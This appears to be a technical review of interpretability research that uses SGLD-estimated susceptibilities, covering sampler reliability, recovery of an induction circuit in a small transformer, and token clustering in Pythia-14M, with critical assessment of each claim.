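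The new step size scales the gradient, the pull towards the trained weights and the variance of the noise by the same factor. If the step sizes were constant, this would change how fast the chain explores but not the distribution it samples. Because they vary along the chain, an exact sampler needs a correction term, which commonly used versions of the algorithm leave out.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) provides the main evidence for this sampler. It tested how well five samplers recover the known local learning coefficient (LLC) of deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. The RMSProp version was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

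The RMSProp version's failures are also easier to detect. When the step size was too large, its estimates became absurd, often exceeding the LLC's maximum possible value. In a test on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer, it returned error values, where plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers. This is an advantage for language models, whose true LLC is unknown.

However, the RMSProp version consistently overestimated the LLC at less degenerate points (those with fewer flat directions), and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. They could test such points only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Plain SGLD was accurate at these points but underestimated the LLC at more degenerate ones. Differences in estimated LLC can therefore partly reflect sampler error that varies with the geometry.

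It is also unclear how far the benchmark carries over to susceptibilities. An LLC estimate needs only the average loss, while a susceptibility needs a covariance, which is harder to estimate from few draws. The benchmark used 50,000 steps per run and discarded the first 90%. It also set $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta$ to about 72,000, so the loss had far more influence over where the chain went than it does at $\gamma = 300$ and $n\beta = 3$. (The losses are on different scales, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is enormous.)

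There is also no general theorem guaranteeing that SGLD converges in this setting. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows faster than that once there are two or more layers. Far enough from the start, the gradient is so large that a step overshoots to a point with even higher loss. In practice, the chains often stay in a reasonable region anyway. Hitchcock and Hoogland call this region the chain's "effective support" and consider it a central open problem to explain what determines it.

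### Correlated draws

Baker and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the quality of the sampling. They say that SGLD produces correlated draws, that averaging over several chains only partly fixes this, and that how the settings affect susceptibilities is poorly understood.

A rough calculation shows how much the correlation could matter. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the $\gamma$ term acts, and with the settings for the 3M model each step keeps 85% of the previous displacement. If the researcher records every step, the squared displacements of successive draws have a correlation of 0.72. Four chains of 100 draws then contain about as much information about the average squared displacement as 64 independent draws. With that many draws, an estimated correlation between two unrelated losses would typically be off by about 0.12. A strong response would still be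 detectable, but a weak response to a single token could easily be noise.

Displacements lose correlation faster in steeper directions, so this calculation somewhat overstates the correlation there. For Pythia-14M, taking 55 steps between draws reduces the correlation, but the step size is a hundred times smaller. Without the preconditioner, displacements in a flat direction would still have a correlation of 0.92 between consecutive draws. The preconditioner should lower this wherever gradients are well below 1, by an amount that depends on the network.

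Averaging over thousands of tokens removes less noise than one would expect, because every token's susceptibility is estimated from the same draws. If the losses on two commas rise and fall together as the weights move, an unrepresentative set of draws shifts both estimates in the same direction. Similar tokens can therefore have similar errors, and the best check is to repeat the estimate with new chains.

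A chain also needs time to move away from the trained weights. Ji and colleagues checked for this drift in their SGLD runs on Pythia-1B. They discarded at least the first 100 steps and split the remaining 60 draws into halves. The mean loss was higher in the second half in 90.5% of about 20,000 cases, so most chains were still drifting. They used a pull towards the trained weights thousands of times weaker than in the susceptibility papers, which makes drift much more likely, but the same check would be easy to apply to any run.

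### How far the draws may travel

The most serious objection concerns the size of the neighbourhood. A susceptibility is supposed to describe the trained network, so the sampled weights must stay close enough to the trained ones to give recognisably the same network.

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD chains travel in Pythia-1B. They used four training checkpoints and moved either one of five components or the whole model, which gave 24 cases with two chains each. They compared how far the weights moved with the typical size of a weight in the same matrix. They also defined a region in which the model's predictions on a bracket-matching task barely change. One requirement was that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, which measures how much they differ, be at most 0.02.

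The standard settings come from DevInterp, Timaeus's software library for this kind of sampling. Ji and colleagues chose the tight settings to try to keep the chains close.

| Settings | $\gamma$ | Step size | Median displacement, relative to weight size | Median KL divergence | Chains ending inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, small steps | 100 | 0.00001 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
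| Standard, large steps | 100 | 0.0001 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| Tight | 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

The standard rows use $n\beta = 636$. Raising it to 1,700 left the displacements unchanged, because the noise term was hundreds of times larger than the gradient term in each update. The tight settings kept the predictions intact, but the gradient then had almost no influence on the chain, so the draws were random noise around the trained weights, drawn from the Gaussian prior. Ji and colleagues conclude that one has to impose the region on the draws directly, since no choice of $\gamma$ makes the chain both local and responsive to the loss.

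They did not test the settings of the susceptibility papers, which have a larger $\gamma$, a much smaller $n\beta$ and, for Pythia, the preconditioner. In those settings, if the $\gamma$ term, which pulls the weights towards their trained values, acted alone, each weight would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = 1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.058. Ji and colleagues' figures imply that a typical weight in Pythia-1B has a magnitude between about 0.013 and 0.024, so a weight could move by roughly two to four times its own size.

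The chains are also long enough to reach this spread. Each Pythia-1.4B chain ran for about 16,000 steps, compared with 160 in Ji and colleagues' test. The loss does reduce the variance in some directions, but with $n\beta = 3$ its second derivative has to reach 100 just to halve the variance, as it does in the one-weight example. The problem probably gets worse in larger models if $\gamma$ stays at 300, since wider networks usually have smaller weights.

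Distance alone is weak evidence of damage, since a large displacement may lie along flat directions. The changes in prediction are stronger evidence, but some of them may come from the choice of task. Pythia was not trained on synthetic bracket strings and was not at a minimum of the loss for them. In the standard runs with small steps on the fully trained model, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81 because the gradient was in effect training the model on the task. This should be less of a problem for susceptibilities, which use text like the model's original training data.

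Susceptibilities would still have meaning if the draws came from the prior, because the covariance identity holds for any $\gamma$ and losses still rise and fall together when the weights move at random. But the draws would no longer depend on the loss, so adding Gaussian noise to the weights, without SGLD, would give nearly the same numbers.

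## Recovering known circuits in a 3-million-parameter transformer

The 3-million-parameter transformer is a good test of whether weight-space measurements identify the right heads, because earlier work had already labelled all sixteen of its attention heads. Below, 1:6 means head 6 in layer 1, counting both from zero.

Five of the heads form an induction circuit, which predicts the next token by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Rosa Ferreira" and later "Rosa" again. At "Ferreira", a previous-token head (0:1 or 0:4) records that the token before it was "Rosa". At the second "Rosa", an induction head (1:6 or 1:7) attends to the position with that record and makes the token there, "Ferreira", more likely to come next. The fifth head, 0:5, attends to the current token.

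### Where the labels came from

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified the attention heads. They identified the previous-token and induction heads from earlier work, which had scored each head by where it attends. They also ablated each head by replacing its output with its average, and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They used a program to sort these tokens into types and checked the results by hand.

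Eleven heads are multigram heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Three of them (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) specialise in closing brackets and similar pairs, such as "neither … nor". The evidence for this label is much stronger for 1:5, where bracket patterns account for 98% of the most affected tokens, than for 1:3 (43%) or 0:7 (23%).

The paper's main subject was the refined local learning coefficient (LLC), which is the LLC from the first section with only one head's weights allowed to vary, the loss computed on a different dataset, or both. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimated it for each head throughout training and found that heads of the same type had similarly shaped curves. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, grouped the heads the same way the labels did.

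The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary training data, but 1:6 had a much higher one on GitHub code, which suggested that it specialises in code. Ablation supported this, because the repeated sequences that depended most on 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on 1:7.

The refined LLC also led to a new finding about how heads in different layers interact. From about training step 8,500 of 50,000, the layer 0 multigram heads seemed to lose information about simple sequences, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suspected that these heads had begun to support the multigram heads in layer 1. They tested this by ablating the layer 0 heads' output only where it fed into head 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the point in training they had predicted.

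A susceptibility is roughly the rate at which a head's refined LLC changes as the data shift, so the two methods have much in common. But the labels come from ablations and attention patterns, so they are a fair standard for judging susceptibilities, even though some of the same researchers produced both.

### From a table of responses to groups of heads

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of their datasets, which include code, legal opinions, emails and mathematics problems. They estimated every token's susceptibility for every head and analysed the two layers separately. Each layer's response matrix has one row per sampled token and eight columns, one per head. They standardised each column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

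They then applied principal component analysis (PCA). For example, a thousand pupils might each sit four science exams and four language exams. Pupils who do well in one exam usually do well in the others, so the first component is overall ability, with about the same weight on every exam. The largest remaining difference may be between pupils who are better at science and those who are better at languages. The second component then has positive weights on the science exams and negative weights on the language exams. This divides the exams into two groups, although PCA had no information about their subjects.

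Here the tokens are the pupils and the heads are the exams. PCA writes the entry for token $i$ and head $j$ as a sum

$$X_{ij} = t_{i1}a_{j1} + t_{i2}a_{j2} + \dots$$

where $a_{jk}$ is the loading of head $j$ on component $k$ and $t_{ik}$ is the token's score. Each component therefore pairs a group of heads with a group of tokens. The claim about structure is that the heads in such a group work together on the tokens paired with them.

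The theoretical argument for this uses modes, patterns linking contexts to continuations. If a shift in the data is a combination of modes, the response matrix is the product of two smaller tables, one linking data to modes and one linking modes to heads. PCA also factors the matrix into two tables, but many other pairs of tables have the same product. The matrix also has only eight columns, so PCA can find at most eight components, far fewer than the number of patterns in text. Baker and colleagues therefore expect PCA to recover only mixtures of modes, or a coarse version of them.

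To interpret the components, they took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fitted each of six patterns:

- **Word start:** a space followed by letters.
- **Word part:** letters that do not end a word.
- **Word end:** letters followed by a space, a bracket or punctuation.
- **Induction pattern:** the second token of a repeated pair, where the first token is normally followed by the second at most 5% of the time. A short list of very common tokens is excluded.
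- **Spacing:** spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Right delimiter:** closing brackets and tokens that contain them.

### What the components contain

| Component | Share of variance, layer 0 | Share of variance, layer 1 | Tokens with extreme scores | Head loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters (+); word starts and spaces (−) | about equal on all heads |
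| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | word ends (+); induction patterns (−) | positive on the induction circuit, negative on the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | right delimiters (−), with other patterns that differ by layer | positive on five heads, including the three bracket heads |

Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation. The tokenizer splits many words into pieces, so a language model has to learn where words begin and end, as infants do. The correlation between susceptibility and loss is very small, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that the component just measures loss, which is low for word endings and high for word starts. However, a small correlation doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship.

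The second component has positive loadings on exactly the five heads of the induction circuit and negative scores on induction patterns. Their product is a negative susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues call expression. The result also holds in three more networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data, even though the circuit uses different heads in each one.

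| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

This is very unlikely to be luck. Someone who knew only how many induction heads each network had and guessed which ones they were would be right in all four runs about once in 50,000 attempts. The circuit differs slightly from the textbook induction circuit, which has no current-token head. The susceptibility papers include that head partly because it loads with the others in every run.

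The third component is less clear. Five heads chosen at random would include all three bracket heads about 2% of the time, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. But the component also includes head 1:4, which seems to specialise in phrasal verbs and in patterns like the slashes in a web address. Baker and colleagues suggest that these could count as generalised brackets. That may be so, but it would be hard for the component to fail a test that defines brackets this loosely.

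### A circuit in two percent of the variance

The induction circuit is one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models, yet it accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1. Nearly all the variance is shared by all the heads. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.99 between the columns for two heads in layer 1. For a typical token, the shared response in that layer is about 16 times as large as the response along the second component.

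A component can be important even if it explains little of the variance. In the exam example, overall ability could account for 95% of the variance, but only the remaining 5% would show which exams are in similar subjects. Similarly, a component on which all the heads load equally doesn't distinguish between them, so any information about circuits has to be in the other components.

Part of the shared response may also come from the estimator's whole-network baseline, which moves a token's values in the same direction for every head. It would be useful to know how much of the 99% remains without that baseline.

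The small share does limit what one can conclude about expression and suppression. Baker and colleagues take the second component to mean that the induction circuit expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them. But PCA requires the loadings of different components to be orthogonal. If the first component has equal loadings on all heads, the loadings of the second must add up to zero, so some heads will have negative loadings even if no head suppresses anything. (A pupil who is better at science than at languages may still be good at languages.)

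*Patterning* reports that once the circuit has formed, the average raw susceptibility to induction patterns is positive for every head, and only its size varies between heads. Judged by sign alone, even the induction heads would be suppressing induction. The second component therefore shows that the circuit's heads respond differently from the others, but not that the two groups have opposite effects on induction.

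*Patterning* also finds that the circuit stands out less clearly when each head's values are not standardised. In the raw matrix, the second component mostly separates layer 0 from layer 1.

### Checks on the result

Such a small share of variance could be noise. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset, and the loadings hardly changed. This rules out an accident in the choice of tokens, but not an error in the sampled weights, which would affect all tokens. The agreement between four separately trained networks is better evidence against such an error.

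Another PCA used a different matrix, built from susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 points during training. The first three components explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second had negative loadings on the six multigram heads in layer 1 and a strong positive loading on head 0:1, while the two induction heads appeared together in the third. So this analysis also separates the induction heads from the multigram heads in layer 1, but no single component contains the whole circuit.

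Baker and colleagues also checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat something easier to measure. They ablated a head by setting its output to zero and recorded how much the loss on each token changed. The correlation between this change and the susceptibility was negligible for heads 0:0 and 1:2 on code and on mathematics problems. In one legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in its ablation effects or in the losses.

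They take this as evidence that susceptibilities carry new information. It is also a little awkward, because the case for susceptibilities rests on agreement with labels that came partly from ablation. Susceptibilities and ablation agree about which heads belong together but apparently not about which tokens a head matters for. All three heads compared are multigram heads, so the comparison leaves out the heads whose function is clearest. It would be useful to test whether, if ablating 1:6 raises the loss on a repeated name, the susceptibility of 1:6 to that name is also unusual.

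Susceptibilities also tend to rise with context length, most steeply for the layer 1 multigram heads. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so the rise would fit with those heads responding more positively to induction patterns, but Baker and colleagues don't have a full explanation.

### Following the response matrix through training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated a single matrix of susceptibilities for all sixteen heads, with 260,000 rows, at four points in training. The title comes from a biological analogy in which tokens correspond to cells and their susceptibilities to levels of gene expression.

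With the layers combined, the first component explains 95.19% of the variance and the second explains 2.62%. *Patterning* later re-estimated the matrix with smaller steps and three times as many draws and found 95.75% and 2.24%, so these shares don't depend much on those settings. But the circuit is harder to see with the layers combined. The second component's loadings are mostly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The circuit's heads have the highest values within their own layer, but the sign no longer separates them from the rest, so someone who didn't already know the circuit would have trouble deciding which heads belong to it.

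To visualise the matrix, Wang, Baker and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm that draws a map keeping points close together if they were close in the original sixteen dimensions. UMAP can distort the distances between groups and create false clusters, so they varied the number of neighbours it uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and ignored anything that didn't appear every time.

The map is a long, thin shape called the rainbow serpent. Position along its length mostly reflects the first component, and the token patterns form coloured bands. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the shape thickens as induction patterns move to one side and word endings to the other. Over the same period, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. Attention scores show that the induction heads form at about this time, so susceptibilities recover both which heads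 belong to the circuit and roughly when it appears.

### The spacing fin

The map also shows a group that nobody had been looking for: spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, such as the indentation in code. The group has separated from the body by step 9,000, and by the end of training it is attached again as a fin. The number of preceding spaces tends to increase towards the fin's outer edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces.

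The heads' average susceptibilities also change steadily with the number of preceding spaces, so the ordering is not just an artefact of UMAP. All four networks develop a fin, but it separates early from the body in only two of them. Spaces are probably prominent partly because the tokenizer often leaves them as separate tokens.

Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that the network has developed a structure, perhaps spread over many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them, though they say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation. Any network that responds smoothly to its context might place a space after forty spaces beside a space after forty-one without counting, because the two contexts are nearly the same. To establish that the network counts, one would need to show that it uses the number of spaces, for example to predict when a run will end.

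The network's sensitivity to spaces was also already partly known. The 2024 classification described the previous-token head 0:4 as especially involved with dates and multiple spaces. Baker and colleagues had found that 0:1 responds to GitHub code differently from most other heads, largely because of the space token. The map added the orderly arrangement by number of preceding spaces.

*Patterning* describes two experiments that changed the training data by hand. In the first, the researchers shortened every run of spaces to a single space and retrained the network. On the original text, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread towards the tail of the serpent. In the second, they gave each closing curly bracket a 50% chance of becoming a run of up to 50 brackets. The retrained network had a new fin made of brackets, ordered by how many brackets came before each one.

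These experiments show that the spacing fin depends on long runs of spaces in the training data. They do not confirm a counting mechanism, because nobody ablated or altered any part of a trained network. The bracket experiment also changed both the network and the text used to map it. The map of the new network used text with long runs of brackets, while the map of the original network used ordinary text, which has few of them. Mapping the original network on the modified text would show whether the new fin required any learning.

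The induction circuit is a successful recovery of known structure, and the spacing fin is a promising lead. The 2024 multigram circuit had stronger support as a discovery than the spacing fin does, because ablation confirmed a specific prediction about which heads worked together and when.

The fin also shows how much PCA can miss. It isn't visible in the first three components, and none of the later ones explains more than about 0.3% of the variance. Baker and colleagues don't expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, which learn more complex patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* looks for clusters of tokens instead.

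## Why tokens cluster, and the 510 clusters found in Pythia-14M

A token's row in the response matrix is called its susceptibility vector. *Towards Spectroscopy* looks for clusters, groups of tokens whose vectors are close to each other and far from most others. It reports 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and gives a theory of why they form.

The theory uses modes, as defined by Chen and Murfet (2025) in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. These are the patterns that Baker and colleagues expected PCA to recover only as mixtures.

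### Modes of the next-token distribution

Fix a context length, say two tokens, and imagine a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Each entry is the probability $q(y|x)$ of the token $y$ after the context $x$. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, writes this table as a sum:

$$q(y|x) = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, v_\alpha(x)\, u_\alpha(y)$$

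Each term is a mode, with a context pattern $v_\alpha$ that assigns a number to every context, a continuation pattern $u_\alpha$ that assigns a number to every token, and a singular value $s_\alpha$ that measures how strong the mode is in the text. Chen and Murfet weight contexts by frequency, so common contexts influence the modes more than rare ones.

The simplest mode is an absolute bigram, in which $y$ always follows $x$ and never appears anywhere else. The pair has its own mode, and the singular value is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a singular value of 0.01. In a collective bigram, several contexts lead to the same token, and that token never follows any other context.

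Real text has messier versions of these. Chen and Murfet calculated approximate modes for contexts of one to three tokens from the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained the Pythia models. In one mode, "to" follows contexts such as "in order", "in response" and "were subjected". In another, a closing bracket follows an opening bracket and a Roman numeral. The calculation leaves out frequency weighting, so a context that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times. The results therefore indicate what kind of pattern to expect, but they aren't the modes as defined.

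### The full-stop example

Pythia-14M has several clusters of capitalised words after a full stop, such as "However" and "These", and a separate cluster of newlines after a full stop. To explain this, *Towards Spectroscopy* works out the modes of a tiny artificial language with three equally common contexts, all ending in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the "capital" context, a newline always follows the "newline" context, and either can follow the "mixed" context. If the mixed context is split evenly, the table of probabilities is:

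| Next token | Capital context | Newline context | Mixed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

To find the singular values, multiply the rows together entry by entry and average over the three contexts. Each row with itself gives $(1 + 0.25)/3 = 5/12$, and the two rows with each other give $0.25/3 = 1/12$. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5/12 & 1/12 \\ 1/12 & 5/12 \end{pmatrix}$$

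has eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/3. The singular values are their square roots, 0.707 and 0.577.

The mode with singular value 0.707 is uniform, with the same weight on all three contexts and on both continuations. The mode with singular value 0.577 is a contrast. It has positive weight on the capital context and on capitalised words, negative weight on the newline context and on newlines, and no weight on the mixed context. The two modes add up to the probability of a capitalised word:

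| Context | Uniform mode | Contrast mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Newline | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For newlines, the signs in the contrast column are the other way round.

The mixed context has no weight in the contrast mode because the algebra requires the patterns of different modes to be orthogonal. *Towards Spectroscopy* explains the zero differently, saying that the mixed context has nothing to contribute to the distinction between capitals and newlines. This sounds right for an even split, but the weight is also zero if a capitalised word follows the mixed context 90% of the time, when the context is no longer very ambiguous. In that case the modes themselves change, with the stronger one becoming mostly about capitalised words and the weaker one mostly about newlines. So a mode need not correspond to what a reader would call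 a pattern, even in a language with three contexts.

### From modes to susceptibility vectors

The model's losses form a table of the same shape, with an entry $\ell_{xy}(w)$ for each token in each context. One can rewrite this table using the same context and continuation patterns, after adding enough extra patterns to make both sets complete:

$$\ell_{xy}(w) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} v_\alpha(x)\, u_\beta(y)\, \Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$$

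$\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$ is the amount of the combined pattern "$v_\alpha$ with $u_\beta$" in the loss table. The sum runs over pairs because the losses, unlike the probabilities, can combine the context pattern of one mode with the continuation pattern of another.

Putting this sum into the covariance formula for a per-token susceptibility gives

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} v_\alpha(x)\, u_\beta(y)\, \chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

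where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ contains one number per component, $-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C, \Phi_{\alpha\beta}]$. The last term, $\bar\chi$, comes from the average loss $L$ and is the same for every token.

The weight $v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y)$ is the token's propensity for that pair of patterns, and depends only on the text. The model's response to the pair, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$, is the same for every token. So each token's susceptibility vector is a sum of the same responses, and only the weights differ.

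This is a reason to expect tokens to cluster. For example, "to" after "in order" and "to" after "in response" both have a high propensity for the mode in which "to" follows such phrases. If the model responds strongly to that mode, that response dominates both sums and the two vectors point in roughly the same direction. The paper's title refers to a similar situation in physics. A chemist shines light on a sample and sees strong absorption at certain frequencies, which reveal how the molecules vibrate. A token is like a light source that emits many frequencies at once, so its response is a mixture, but tokens with similar mixtures should have similar responses.

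### What the argument assumes

The formula for $\chi_{xy}$ is an identity, and a similar one would hold for any complete set of patterns. SVD helps explain clusters only if a few terms dominate the sum. *Towards Spectroscopy* therefore also requires that the context match only a few context patterns, that the token match only a few continuation patterns, and that the pairs in which both patterns come from the same mode outweigh the others.

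These conditions are more demanding than they look. They already fail in the full-stop example, for a capitalised word after the capital context:

| | Uniform continuation pattern | Contrast continuation pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **Uniform context pattern** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **Contrast context pattern** | 0.87 | 0.87 |

A token's propensities form a multiplication table, with context weights along one side and continuation weights along the other. If a token has a high propensity for two different modes, at least one of the entries that mix those modes must also be high. So the condition on matching pairs can hold only when a single mode explains almost entirely why the token follows its context.

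Tokens with similar propensities have similar susceptibilities only under a further assumption, that the model's response to the weaker modes is small. Two different contexts can have similar propensities only in the stronger modes. When all the modes are included, the contexts' weights on the modes are always exactly orthogonal, so the weaker modes separate them. If the model responded strongly to those modes, the susceptibility vectors would be separated too.

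*Towards Spectroscopy* recognises this and concludes that the model separates tokens according to the modes it has learned. Chen and Murfet give reasons to expect weak responses to small modes. A network has limited capacity, so it cannot memorise every rare pair of tokens, and there is evidence that networks learn coarse distinctions before fine ones. They also prove that an SGLD chain run on the real text stays close to one run on text without the small modes, provided that the gradients barely depend on those modes and the pull towards the trained weights is strong enough. They did not measure whether the assumption about gradients holds in a language model.

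The most serious limitation is that nobody can calculate the modes of real text for contexts of realistic length. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, which gives about 127 trillion possible contexts of just three tokens. Almost none of them occur, and the contexts in the experiment are usually much longer. So nobody can check whether the tokens in a cluster share a dominant mode. The theory plausibly explains why clusters exist, but it didn't predict which ones the search would find. One could partially test the theory by calculating modes for contexts of up to three tokens and checking whether tokens with similar weights in the strongest modes have similar susceptibility vectors.

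### Searching 780,000 tokens

The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens, each with its context, from each of 13 parts of the Pile. These include code, web pages, court opinions, patents, scientific papers, forum posts, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and maths problems written by a computer program. They estimated each token's susceptibility for 32 components. After standardising the values and removing the response shared by all components, they connected each token to its 45 nearest neighbours to form a graph. The connection between tokens $i$ and $j$ has the weight

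$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\chi_i-\chi_j\|^2}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the distance from token $i$ to its 45th neighbour. Dividing by these distances allows for the fact that neighbours are further apart in some regions than in others.

A good cluster has strong connections inside it and weak ones to everything else. Conductance measures this. For a set of tokens $S$, with $\bar S$ as all the other tokens,

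$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S,\bar S)}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S),\,\mathrm{vol}(\bar S)\big)}$$

The numerator is the total weight of the connections that leave the set. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(S)$, is the sum of the connection weights of every token in the set, so internal connections are counted twice. If a small set's internal connections have a total weight of 450 and those leaving it total 100, the volume is $2 \times 450 + 100 = 1{,}000$ and the conductance is $100/1{,}000 = 0.1$. A set of tokens chosen at random has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all of its connections lead outside.

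There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the researchers adapted an algorithm that Andersen, Chung and Lang published in 2009. It uses personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's original method for ranking web pages. Imagine someone who starts at one token, the seed, and keeps moving along connections at random, preferring the strong ones. At each step there is a 0.1% chance of jumping back to the seed. Tokens where this walker spends more time get a higher rank. The full search works as follows:

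1. Choose a seed at random from the tokens not yet visited.
2. Calculate approximate ranks from the seed, which gives a rank above zero to roughly 10,000 tokens.
3. Sort these tokens by rank. Calculate the conductance of the top two, the top three and so on, and keep the group with the lowest value.
4. If the group contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the seed was in the dense main body of the data. Mark all the ranked tokens as visited.
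5. If the group has fewer than 20 tokens, treat the seed as an isolated point and mark only the seed as visited.
6. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster and mark its tokens as visited.
7. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

Most early seeds fall in the main body, and the search quickly rules out large parts of it. Later seeds are more likely to fall in the smaller groups around the edge, where the search finds most clusters.

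The published settings contain no upper limit on conductance, so a group of tokens counts as a cluster because of its size, even if it is only slightly better connected inside than outside. The 510 clusters have a mean size of 976 tokens, so they contain at most 64% of the sample.

### What the clusters contain

*Towards Spectroscopy* emphasises two kinds of result. The search often puts the same symbol in different clusters when it has different functions:

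| Symbol | Use in one cluster | Use in another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| `*` | multiplication sign in algebra (C57) | marker for italics in Markdown, a simple formatting language (C504) |
| `(` | start of a function's argument, as in f(x) (C81) | start of a multiple-choice option, as in (a) (C241) |
| `.` | decimal point (C127) | end of a sentence in a maths problem (C198) |
| `/` | separator in dates (C3) | separator in web addresses (C322) |
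| `00` | minutes in a time such as 12:00 (C389) | value in hexadecimal code (C65) |

The clustering also groups different tokens together when they have the same function. One cluster contains the variable names h, u, y, o and w after a multiplication sign. Others contain "will", "must", "should" and "would" after the subject of a sentence, or "thus", "therefore" and "hence".

This would be expected if the vectors reflect both a token's identity and its role in the text. But the tokenizer may explain some of the splits. Tokenizers like Pythia's usually treat a symbol with a space before it as a different token from the same symbol without one. The bracket in "f(x)" has no space before it, but the one in "Which is smallest? (a)" does. The model therefore probably receives two different tokens, and separating them requires no information about their functions. The same could apply to asterisks,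 and to the separate clusters for opening and closing quotation marks. The decimal point and the 00 are better evidence that the vectors reflect a token's role, since they are normally the same tokens in both uses.

Some clusters seem to follow each other. Consider how the model would process this piece of HTML, the markup language of web pages:

`<a href="help.html">Help</a>`

There are clusters for the opening `<`, tag names such as `a`, the attribute `href`, the `="` that follows it, and the `>` that ends the opening tag. Other clusters cover the `</`, the tag name and the final `>` of the closing tag. To predict the `a` in the closing tag, the model has to use the `a` in the opening tag, which it had to predict earlier. *Towards Spectroscopy* calls these linked clusters, and describes similar networks of clusters for blocks of code, LaTeX formulas and multiple-choice questions. One could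 draw a link from one cluster to another whenever the contexts of tokens in the second often contain tokens from the first.

The paper takes these networks as a sign that linked patterns in the data lead to interacting structure in the model. However, HTML would produce these links whatever the model learned, because its tags have to come in that order. To show that the model's own structure is linked, one would need to find, for example, that changing a component that responds strongly to opening tags also affects how the model predicts closing tags.

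The 510 clusters don't correspond one-to-one with distinct patterns. Four of them are for an opening `<` in HTML, and at least four are for the multiplication sign. The published pseudocode stops visited tokens from being seeds but leaves them in the graph, so one pattern could produce several overlapping clusters, although the main text says that each token belongs to only one cluster. Some clusters also combine unrelated uses, such as the names inside closing HTML tags and the letter "b" in citation codes.

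Clusters also vary a lot in how general they are. One contains over 7,000 prepositions, while another contains only the number 16 in calls to functions whose names start with "DSP16". That cluster probably comes from very few files. The researchers took equal samples from all 13 parts of the Pile, so the Enron emails count as much as the general web pages. This helps explain why "enron", "ENRON" and "Enron" after the @ sign in email addresses each have a cluster.

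### How reliable the labels are

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a label for each cluster, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. Most labels are specific, such as "Closing brace } in code blocks". A few clusters have no useful label, including one labeled "Not clear".

To check the labels, the researchers judged whether individual tokens fitted their cluster's theme. The main text describes a check of 30 randomly selected clusters, but the appendix reports 30 random tokens from each of twelve clusters. The researchers chose some of the twelve at random and picked the others for their variety of tokens, or as good examples of patterns in meaning or grammar.

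Excluding tokens that the researchers found unclear, more than 90% fitted in seven of the twelve clusters, including all the randomly chosen ones. The worst result was for a large cluster labelled as capital letters in names, where 15 tokens fitted, 12 didn't and 3 were unclear. The typical cluster therefore seems to have a theme, but twelve clusters are weak evidence about the other 498.

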